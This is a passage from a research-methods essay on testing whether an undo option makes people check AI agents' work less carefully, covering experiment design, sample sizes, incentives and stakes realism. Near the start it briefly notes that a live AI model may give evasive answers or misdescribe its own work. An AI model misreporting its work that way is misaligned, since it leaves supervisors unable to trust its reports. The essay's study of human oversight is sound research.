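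A live model can also give evasive answers or misdescribe its own work in ways that a script's author would not anticipate. Researchers could run the scripted experiment first and a smaller live one afterwards. They should try more than one model, as Ellis and Huang did when they repeated their analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.4 and got similar main results.

### Separating undo from beliefs about undo

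Researchers can vary the recoverable share of the loss without lying to participants. In one version of the experiment, every missed mistake is later discovered, so undo restores 80% of the loss. In the other, only half of the missed mistakes are discovered, so undo restores 40% on average. Half the participants in each version read the exact figures beforehand. The others read that undo can reverse part of the damage from mistakes that are discovered, which is true in both versions.

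For people who read the figures, the best checking time is 11 seconds per job when undo restores 80% and 77 seconds when it restores 40%. People who read only the general description can't tell which version they have until the session ends, so they should spend equal time checking in both. If they don't, the difference is due to chance or a software fault. Comparing people who read the figures with people who didn't, for the same version of undo, then shows how beliefs about undo affect checking. As in the office-worker example, someone who assumes undo restores 80% when it restores 40% would triple her expected loss.

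Researchers could measure what participants believe about undo by asking how much of a $60 loss it would return if ten people each missed a $6 mistake, and paying 25 cents for an answer within $3 of the correct amount. This payment rewards people for naming the range they think most likely, which may not contain their average expectation. Asking before the task draws attention to undo, but participants asked afterwards may adjust their answers to justify what they did. Researchers can ask a random half before the task and the rest afterwards, then compare the results.

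Ellis and Huang's experiment shows why beliefs are worth measuring. Each participant had two agents, one given their instructions and one given their earlier choices, and had to pick one to make decisions that could determine their bonus. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that did better, which is not clearly more than the 50% expected from guessing. This result alone doesn't show whether participants wrongly predicted which agent would do better or didn't care. But 82% picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the main problem was probably that their expectations were wrong. Participants stated their expectations after choosing, though, and some may have made them fit the choice.

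### The rule against deception

Experimental economists have a strong norm against deceiving participants, and their journals often reject studies that do. Many consider deception unethical. They also worry that deceived participants will stop believing instructions, so researchers won't be able to tell what incentives they are responding to. Most economists count false statements as deception but accept that researchers may leave some things out, although they disagree about how much. Psychologists are more tolerant of deception. The fake eye tracker in the helmet experiments would have broken the economists' rule.

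Two of the agent studies deceived participants or came close to it. Chiatti and colleagues gave some participants correct answers from a dataset and let them think that an AI had produced them. Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a dangerous command that the agent was not going to run. Neither step is necessary in a simulated account, because if a participant approves the deletion of a simulated contract, the agent deletes it and she loses money. Researchers who want to call the agent an AI can record a real model's work, including its mistakes, and tell participants that they are supervising a recording.

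Participants also need to know that the agent makes mistakes. If everyone sees one mistake in ten jobs, researchers can truthfully say that the agent makes one mistake in every ten jobs on average, without saying when it will happen or which outcome interests them most. Ellis and Huang similarly did not tell participants that the researchers would use their later choices to score the agents, because people might then have chosen whatever matched their instructions.

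### Outcomes and formulas

Researchers should measure what people actually hand over. Chiatti and colleagues asked 56 people, after each of seven questions, whether they would reject an AI's help on a similar task, use it and check the result, or delegate fully. People chose to check in 59% of cases and to delegate fully in 12%. But these choices had no consequences, and promising to check takes no effort. They therefore propose recording how much of a task people hand over, how they inspect the work, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. Chiatti and colleagues have not yet tested this.

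The office experiment can record all of this with the following outcomes:

| Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share delegated | Jobs delegated ÷ jobs offered |
| Riskiness of delegated jobs | Average of p × L over the jobs delegated |
| Permissions granted | Permissions granted ÷ permissions offered |
| Inspection time | Minutes with the log or a file open ÷ jobs done by the agent |
| Detection rate, H | Seeded errors caught ÷ seeded errors |
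| False-alarm rate, F | Correct actions flagged ÷ correct actions |
| Sensitivity, d′ | z(H) − z(F) |
| Residual loss | Money still lost after checking and after the safety net has worked ÷ jobs done by the agent |

In the second row, p is the chance of an error and L is the loss it would cause without a safety net. If researchers instead used the loss with undo, delegation would look safer in the undo group even if everyone delegated the same jobs. They should also report each permission separately, because permission to delete files matters more than permission to read them.

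d′ ("d-prime") measures how well someone tells errors from correct actions, regardless of how readily she flags things. It equals z(share of errors caught) minus z(share of correct actions flagged), where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. Someone who catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of correct actions has a d′ of 1.68. If an undo option lowers those rates to 60% and 8%, her d′ hardly changes, at 1.66. If it lowers only her detection rate, to 60%, her d′ falls to 1.10.

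This formula does not work for one person with one seeded error, because her detection rate is either 0% or 100%, which makes z infinite. Researchers can instead calculate d′ from the whole group's rates, although this tends to understate d′ when some people flag much more than others.

The experiment should measure more than inspection time, because people can look in the wrong place. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how confident people are), behavioral oversight (what they do) and effective oversight (whether their checks could reveal the problem). Participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task even though their success at finding defects varied widely. In the office experiment, the experimenter could use software to record whether a participant opened the file that contained the error, and then ask how sure she is that the job went well.

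Residual loss leaves out the time that undo saves, so researchers have to report it alongside inspection time.

### The selection trap

Suppose people catch 60% of the agent's mistakes when it moves files and 20% when it deletes them, whether or not they have undo. Suppose also that deletions make up a fifth of the jobs they delegate without undo and half of those they delegate with it.

| | Without undo | With undo |
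|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for moves | 60% | 60% |
| Detection rate for deletions | 20% | 20% |
| Deletions as a share of delegated jobs | 20% | 50% |
| Overall detection rate | 52% | 40% |

The overall detection rate falls by 12 percentage points even though nobody has become less vigilant. Undo can also change who delegates. Cautious people who use the agent only because undo is available may check more than those who would have used it anyway, so the average could hide a fall in vigilance among the others.

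Köbis and colleagues faced this problem in a study of cheating. Participants earned 1 to 6 cents per die roll, depending on the number they or their agent reported. In the first study, with 597 people, the researchers decided who had to delegate. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. The share fell to about 75% among people who wrote explicit rules for the agent, 50% among those who chose examples for it to learn from, and 15% among those who set a dial between accuracy and profit.

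In the second study, with 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The researchers compared these volunteers with everyone in the group that could not delegate. This comparison is not fully random, because people who want to cheat may be keener to delegate. Selection probably did little harm, since the results closely matched those of the first study, in which delegation was compulsory, but nobody could have known this without that study. Results also differed greatly between ways of instructing the agent, so an experiment on undo should keep that part of the screen identical with and without it.

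The office experiment should therefore have a choice stage and an assigned stage. In the choice stage, participants see twelve jobs and how much an error in each would cost, from 60 cents to $6. They decide which jobs to delegate and which permissions to grant. In the assigned stage, everyone supervises the same ten jobs, so that the groups can be compared fairly. The agent does the delegated jobs from the choice stage only after the assigned stage, because people with undo might otherwise see more mistakes and become more careful before the comparison began.

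### Separating choice from effort

A lending experiment offers another solution. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) worked with a South African lender that mailed offers to about 58,000 former clients at randomly chosen interest rates. Some applicants then learned that they would pay a lower rate than they had been offered. Comparing people who had accepted the same offer but paid different rates showed how the rate itself affected repayment. The effect of who had accepted could be seen among people who paid the same rate after accepting different offers. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence of selection. They roughly estimate that moral hazard explained 13 to 21% of defaults.

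The same approach to undo needs three groups:

| Group | While choosing jobs | While the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| A | No undo | No undo |
| B | No undo | Undo |
| C | Undo | Undo |

Groups A and B choose jobs under the same conditions, so a difference in their checking shows the effect of having undo. Groups B and C both have undo while the agent works, so a difference between them comes from the choice stage. The two groups may have chosen different jobs, or people in group C may have delegated a job because they already planned not to check it. Karlan and Zinman note the same limit in their design, which can't fully separate risky borrowers from those who planned to make less effort.

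A fourth group, which chose jobs with undo and then lost it, would complete the design but break a promise. The lender only lowered the rate. Its staff presented the new rate simply as what the computer had set, not as a special deal. Researchers could introduce undo just as plainly to reduce the effect of the surprise itself. To stay honest, the instructions could mention that the software may add features before the agent starts.

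Karlan and Zinman could also check that the later rate came as a surprise. If nobody knew about it in advance, it should not have affected people's decisions to apply, and it did not. Similarly, if the surprise works here, groups A and B should delegate the same jobs, apart from chance differences.

### How many participants it needs

Suppose each participant sees one seeded error in the assigned stage and either catches it or does not. To have 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need about this many people in each group:

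n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates without and with undo. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Detection rate without undo | Detection rate with undo | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 264 |
| 40% | 30% | 353 |
| 13.6% | 9% | 739 |

The last row starts from the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous command. It requires twice as many participants as the row above, even though detection falls by a third instead of a quarter, because the fall is smaller in percentage points. Researchers could use fewer participants by planting easier errors, but those may not show how undo affects detection of the errors people usually miss.

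With 353 people in each of the six groups, the experiment would need 2,118 participants. The main comparison of undo with no undo could combine the groups with and without a cap, giving 706 people on each side. It could then detect a smaller effect than the table suggests, a fall from 40% to about 33%. Testing whether a cap reduces the effect of undo would again take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

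These numbers apply only to the assigned stage, in which everyone sees the error. If only half the participants delegated a particular job in the choice stage, as in the second study by Köbis and colleagues, researchers would need twice as many people for the same number of observations, and the comparison would still have the selection problem.

### One error or several

Planting several errors per person reduces the number of participants needed, but by less than it might seem, because someone who misses one error is likely to miss the next. If each person sees m errors and the correlation between her results is ρ, researchers can multiply the number of people by:

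[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If each participant encounters six errors and their responses to those errors have a correlation of 0.3, the experiment would need 147 people per group, instead of the 353 needed with one error. Each further error reduces the required number by less, and even with unlimited errors the experiment would need 106 people per group.

With several errors per person, researchers can also estimate how well each participant tells errors from correct actions. But frequent errors are easier to notice than rare ones, and catching the first may make a participant suspicious for the rest of the session. If people with and without undo react differently to that first error, their later results will reflect both the effect of undo and what they have learned.

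A good compromise is to base the main test on the first serious error, recruit enough people for that test, and plant more errors later in the session. The later errors can show how people respond to experience without affecting the main result.

### When failures appear and what people learn

The software should randomly select when the first serious error appears, for example in the second, fifth or ninth job. The people who see it early will then differ only by chance from those who see it late, which may not have been true of Anthropic's testers.

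Researchers should also vary whether and when participants see the agent fail before the serious error. Participants studied by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed more careful right after a visible failure, but that evidence came from few people. In the office experiment, one group could watch the agent fail to open a file one job before the serious error, another could watch this happen four jobs before it, and a third could see no failure. If undo makes people less careful mainly when the agent has been working smoothly, the difference in care between the undo groups should be largest among participants who saw no failure.

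People may also delegate more as an experiment goes on. In the video study, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by an estimated 22% with each task, which compounds to about 3.3 times the odds by the seventh task. Practice, fatigue and growing familiarity could each explain this. The order of the videos could also have contributed, because it was the same for all the early participants, although the estimate hardly changed after Chiatti and colleagues adjusted for which video people had seen. Researchers can largely avoid this ordering problem by randomizing the order of tasks for everyone.

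In a single hour, participants have little chance to learn what undo restores, because they find out about missed mistakes only at the end. Four sessions over a month would give them several chances. After the second session, the software could openly add undo for half the people who lack it and remove it for half of those who have it. This would show whether people react differently to gaining undo, losing it and having had it all along, as the results for go-karts and bicycle helmets suggest they might.

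Longer studies lose participants, and dropout rates may differ between groups. Someone without undo who loses $6 in the first session may not come back. Those who remain in that group would then be luckier or more careful, and undo would seem to reduce vigilance more than it does. Researchers can pay most of the fee at the end to discourage people from leaving. They should also report how many people leave each group, and treat the first session as the main test because it includes nearly everyone.

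### Preregistration and manipulation checks

Before collecting data, researchers should publicly register their main outcomes, sample size, rules for excluding people and planned analysis. An experiment with eight outcomes and six groups allows so many comparisons that some will look significant by chance. Researchers could choose two main outcomes, whether participants catch the first error in the assigned stage and the share of jobs they delegate, and apply a stricter significance threshold to both.

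Registration does not guarantee a sound plan. Webb (2026), in *AI & Delegation and Source Labelling*, registered an experiment on whether 600 Australians would accept advice about credit cards from a bank or an AI. Webb states that 150 people per group are enough to detect a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 62%. The standard sample size formula gives about 264 per group, and with 150 the power is only about 56%. Webb also names three main outcomes, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 14% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level.

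Some participants in Webb's experiment also receive good or bad news about an earlier choice, depending on whether they chose correctly. Those who get bad news are therefore likely to be worse at the task, as stated in the plan, and their later decisions may differ for that reason. The office experiment avoids this problem because the software assigns who sees an early failure.

Webb asks participants who gave the advice. This is a useful manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed what the researchers varied. In the office experiment, researchers could ask participants whether they had undo and which actions it covered. If many people in the undo group didn't know they had it, researchers could conclude little about undo from a finding of no effect.

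Researchers should not drop the people who fail this check. Remembering an undo button is harder than remembering that there was none, so dropping them would remove more inattentive people from the undo group and make those who remain in it look unusually vigilant. It is safer to exclude people using a quiz about the general rules that everyone takes before the software assigns the groups, because those exclusions can't make the groups differ.

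## Do laboratory stakes tell us how people behave when losses are real?

Laboratory stakes are only a partial guide to how people behave when losses are real. People avoid risk more when large sums of money are real than when they are imaginary. People also think for longer when rewards are very large, but they often make the same mistakes. Low stakes can therefore lead an experiment to overstate or understate the effect of an undo option.

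Stakes realism is how closely the gains and losses in an experiment resemble those people face outside it. In the simulated office account, a participant who misses a serious mistake loses $6 from a bonus that researchers have just given her. Losing a signed contract at work costs far more, and the contract belongs to the worker's team. A client may also suffer, and her manager may think less of her. Some experiments involve no real loss and only ask people to imagine one.

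### Real and imaginary money

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) studied the first two differences. They gave 212 people, mostly students, ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch.

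Participants were later given the same list with prizes 20, 50 or 90 times as large. Many went through it twice, first for imaginary money and then for real money. The table shows the average number of times they chose the safe lottery.

| Size of large prizes | People who faced both versions | Small prizes, real | Large prizes, imaginary | Large prizes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
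| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious when large prizes were real, but hardly changed their choices when the prizes were imaginary. Economists call this difference hypothetical bias. In the version with the largest real prizes, the risky lottery paid $346.50 or $9, and six of the 18 participants refused any chance of getting the $9.

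Participants always saw the small prizes first, so practice or boredom could explain some of the change. Harrison and colleagues raised this problem in a comment, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2005). Holt and Laury had repeated the small prizes at the end to check for this, but people may have given the same answers just to be consistent. Holt and Laury (2005) then collected new data without order effects, and larger real prizes still made people more cautious.

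People who only imagine handing a task to an agent may therefore seem bolder than they would be with a valuable contract at stake. But these lotteries paid only gains, so nobody could lose their own money. Later experiments with prizes of only a few dollars have mostly found little or no difference between choices made for real and imaginary money.

### Does more money make people more careful?

Choosing a lottery takes little effort, whereas checking an agent's log takes a lot. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for good performance. Pay helped most in tasks that reward attention and persistence, such as memory and clerical work. In one study, people who earned 10 cents per item recalled 12.0 of 28 accounting controls, compared with 9.8 for people paid a flat fee. Checking a long log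 probably also rewards attention and persistence.

The most common result, however, was no change in average performance. Starting to pay people made a difference more often than raising their pay did. The review was informal and did not sample studies at random. Holt and Laury's later results show that it underestimated how much large stakes can affect choices about risk.

In a few studies, paying participants made them do worse. In one, participants predicted which students had won honors, with the help of a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants were right 66% of the time, while those who earned 10 cents per trial relied less on the formula and were right 63%. The difference is small, but high stakes could similarly lead people to overrule a reliable agent.

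Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested much larger rewards on 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students answered questions that people often get wrong, such as how likely a woman is to have cancer after a positive test. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to a bonus of $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the typical student's monthly income.

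Students with the larger bonus spent 39% longer on each question, but they improved significantly only on the cognitive reflection test, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. Questions on that test have an obvious but wrong answer, and a moment's thought can reveal the mistake. On the other tasks, students mostly seemed not to know the right approach, and extra time did not help them find it. Economists and graduate-level students who tried to predict the results expected much larger improvements.

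If the same is true of agents' errors, low stakes will distort how long people spend checking more than the share of errors they detect. A user with more to lose might look again at a list of deletions and notice the contract. But a larger reward might only have made the programmers who missed silent defects repeat the same uninformative tests.

### How low stakes could distort the effect of undo

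An experiment on undo measures the difference between two groups, so it could still give the right answer if low stakes made both groups equally careless. Based on the checking model, equal carelessness seems unlikely. The table uses the original office-worker numbers and changes only the loss from an error.

| Cost of an error | Checking without undo | Checking with undo | Errors caught without undo | Errors caught with undo |
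|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| $200 | 3.2 min | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 6.4 min | 3.2 min | 96% | 80% |
| $10,000 | 11.0 min | 7.8 min | 99.6% | 98% |

Suppose the real loss is $1,000, and at that loss an undo option lowers the detection rate by 16 percentage points. An experiment with a $200 loss would show a drop of 80 points, and one with a $40 loss would show none. Real people respond less sharply than in this example, but the same problem could arise whenever one group has almost stopped checking.

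In the original example, a job that takes the worker seven minutes to do herself is worth delegating only with undo. If an error costs $200, delegating the job costs $5.22 without undo and $2 with it, so she should delegate either way. Low stakes can therefore hide the effect of undo on delegation, because nearly everyone is willing to delegate without it.

Researchers can avoid these distortions without putting $1,000 at risk, because behavior in the model depends on the size of the loss relative to the value of a minute. The office worker could lose 1,000 minutes' worth of her time. A participant who can lose $6 and earns 10 cents a minute typing receipts could lose only 60 minutes' worth. A $100 loss would match the office worker's ratio, as would a $10 loss if typing paid one cent a minute. But few people would keep typing for one cent a minute, and boredom would then affect their checking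 more than the lost wages would.

### Paying for one job in a hundred

Researchers often make high stakes affordable by paying for one randomly chosen decision. Suppose a participant supervises 100 jobs and a missed mistake costs $200, but the software picks only one job to count. Each missed mistake then has an expected cost of $2:

$200 × 1/100 = $2

Making only one job count can greatly reduce vigilance because the participant spends time on every job but can lose money on only one. In the simulated office, if every job counted, the best checking time would be 5.3 minutes per job, and she would catch 99.5% of the mistakes. When only one job counts, the best time falls to 42 seconds per job, and she catches half.

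Random payment also exaggerates the effect of undo, which would lower the detection rate from 50% to zero, compared with a drop of two percentage points if every job counted.

Random payment is better suited to choices about what to delegate. When someone chooses between two lotteries, her choice is equally likely to count whichever one she picks, so random payment doesn't change which one is better. However, Holt and Laury, who paid for only one of each participant's ten choices, thought this probably weakened the incentives.

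People may not think in expected values. A participant might check every job as carefully as if she knew it would count and could lose her $200. A pilot study could test this by comparing a certain $2 loss with a 1% chance of a $200 loss. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* reports a related approach to Holt and Laury's task, in which only some participants are paid and the size of the payments, the chance of receiving one, or both vary.

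### Money that participants have just been given

People sometimes gamble more freely with money they have just won or been given. Economists call this the house-money effect, after casino players who feel they are betting the casino's money. A participant who receives $10 and loses $6 may feel she has gained $4, so she may check the agent's work less than she would if her own savings were at risk.

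Holt and Laury's data offer a limited test of the house-money effect. After the round with large real prizes, participants made the original low-stakes choices again. Of the 46 people who had just won $77, 21 chose the safe lottery as often as before, 11 chose it more often and 14 less often, so winning a large sum didn't make people noticeably bolder. But they couldn't lose the $77 in the last round, and the house-money effect concerns risks taken with the windfall itself.

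A common remedy is an earned endowment, money that participants work for before they can lose it, as they did in the flood game's clicking task. In the office experiment, researchers could pay half the participants $10 for typing receipts and give the others $10 after the same amount of typing, but not as payment for it. If undo had the same effect in both groups, house money would be less of a concern.

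Even money that participants earned half an hour earlier may not feel like savings. Researchers could pay participants a week before the experiment, so the money has time to become part of their budget, then ask them to bring some of it back. But people who had already spent it might stay away, and the remaining participants could be unusually careful with money.

### Do risk games predict what people do elsewhere?

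A researcher could give people a short risk game with and without an undo option instead of building an office account. The balloon game from the helmet experiment would be an easy choice, but players who take more risk in it usually also earn more. *Development and Validation of a New Risk-Taking Game* (Määttänen, Palomäki and colleagues, 2025) identifies this overlap between risk taking and success as a weakness of the game.

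Their alternative is a shooting game in which points rise toward the edge of a board, but a shot beyond the edge brings a large penalty. Players aimed more cautiously when the penalty was larger or the simulated gun was less accurate, as they should. Yet their aim was only weakly related to how they played the balloon game. How players adjusted their aim after a gain or penalty explained their self-reported risk taking rather well, while the balloon game did not. The studies comparing these measures had 21 to 66 participants, so the exact relationships are uncertain.

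Larger studies also give little reason to treat one game as a measure of risk taking in general. Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults. People's descriptions of their own risk taking were related to activities such as smoking, but only weakly to their choices in games. Charness and colleagues (2020) tested several laboratory measures on a panel of Dutch adults. The measures were related to financial choices in the laboratory but not to people's financial, health and employment decisions outside it.

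These results concern differences between people, while an experiment on an undo option compares group averages, so a game that ranks individuals badly could still show that undo makes people bolder on average. Researchers should still measure delegation itself, because if one game barely predicts behavior in another, an effect in either is weak evidence about how people delegate deletions.

They also need to separate boldness from good judgment, which overlap in the balloon game. In the office experiment, delegating half of the jobs could raise average earnings and delegating the other half could lower them, even with undo. If people with undo delegated more of both kinds, they would probably have become bolder in general. If they delegated more of only the profitable ones, they would be making good use of the protection.

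### Following a faulty robot through smoke

More realistic danger doesn't necessarily make people more critical of a machine. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by Robinette, Wagner and others with 42 volunteers, mostly students. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first entered the wrong room and drove in circles. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

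While the volunteers were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had entered through. According to R&D World, 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit.

Robinette told Georgia Tech that all the volunteers followed the robot regardless of its earlier performance. He was probably excluding tests in which the robot also made obvious errors during the emergency, because people questioned its directions only in those tests. Even in those tests, some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

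In the researchers' earlier virtual simulations, people had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports a series of such experiments, in which people could choose whether to let a robot guide them through a virtual maze. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may increase overtrust, perhaps because frightened people hand over responsibility. Comparing the maze with the smoke-filled building can't establish this, because the building also had a physical robot, a different route and experimenters nearby, and people weren't randomly assigned to one setting or the other.

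The volunteers may not have felt much danger either, even though the smoke made the scene look real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers considered other explanations, including that participants may have known they were safe, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment.

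No independent team seems to have replicated the result. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, cite a second study with the same conclusion, but Wagner worked on both. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, ran physical evacuations with 14 people to model how they moved, not to test whether they trusted a faulty robot.

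Other studies found much less obedience. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes another team's experiment in which a physical robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes earlier simulations in which people often followed the crowd instead of the robot. The 42 volunteers had no crowd to follow, so being alone may have mattered as much as the smoke.

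Participants in any test of safety nets know that ethical researchers will try to keep them from serious harm, and some of the Volvo drivers said so after hitting the obstacle. Even the group without undo therefore has some protection, which could make the difference between the groups smaller than it would be at work.

### Raising the stakes without harming anyone

Wagner and colleagues write that people may panic and hurt themselves in a convincing staged emergency, while their behavior in an unconvincing one may reveal little about how they would act in a real one. The researchers therefore used virtual reality to simulate fires and shootings. Experiments on office agents can use milder methods, though each has limits.

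| Method | What it makes more realistic | Main ethical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own files in a sandbox | They know and value the contents | Files may contain other people's private information |
| Earned money at risk | The loss feels more like their own | Everyone must leave with fair pay for their time |
| Feedback from other people | Errors can embarrass them or harm someone | Nobody's job should suffer, and anyone who bears a cost must agree first |
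| Field experiment at work | Losses, colleagues and deadlines are real | Colleagues and clients may suffer without having agreed |

Researchers could have an agent work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a participant's own files, so that the originals stay untouched. People should recognize errors in their own files more easily than in invented ones, but they lose nothing if the copy is damaged. Researchers could therefore ask anyone who misses an error to repair the copy by hand before leaving. The repair would take time, as fixing a real mistake would, and the consent form could state the longest possible delay. Letting participants think the originals were in danger would be deceptive and could cause distress.

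When participants risk money they have earned, researchers can't let the losses grow without limit. A participant might earn $12 that she is certain to keep and another $10 that she can lose. Her loss is capped at $10, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one mistake could ruin them.

Researchers could also put the worker's reputation at stake. Another participant could receive the finished folder and rate how carefully the worker had checked it, or lose part of a bonus if a file was missing. People who shared a monitoring task worked harder when they expected individual feedback, so such feedback would probably increase checking both with and without undo. The researchers could also vary whether the other participant sees the error before the worker reverses it. Undo would restore the file either way, but it would come too late to protect the worker's reputation if the other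 participant had already seen the error.

A single field experiment can cover all four gaps. An employer that planned to introduce undo anyway could give it to a randomly chosen half of its teams three months before the rest. Nobody would lose protection they already had. Researchers could limit the harm by keeping a backup for every team, which wouldn't affect behavior as long as employees didn't know about it. But if someone in a team without undo asked whether a deleted contract was gone for good, the support staff would have to reveal the backup or lie.

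Planting errors in real work is also risky, because a colleague could act on one before the researchers corrected it. The researchers could instead wait for the agent to make its own mistakes and find them by comparing the folder with the backup. Serious mistakes may be so rare that measuring detection rates this way would require hundreds of teams. Researchers could therefore use the experiment to measure delegation and checking time, and measure detection rates in the laboratory.
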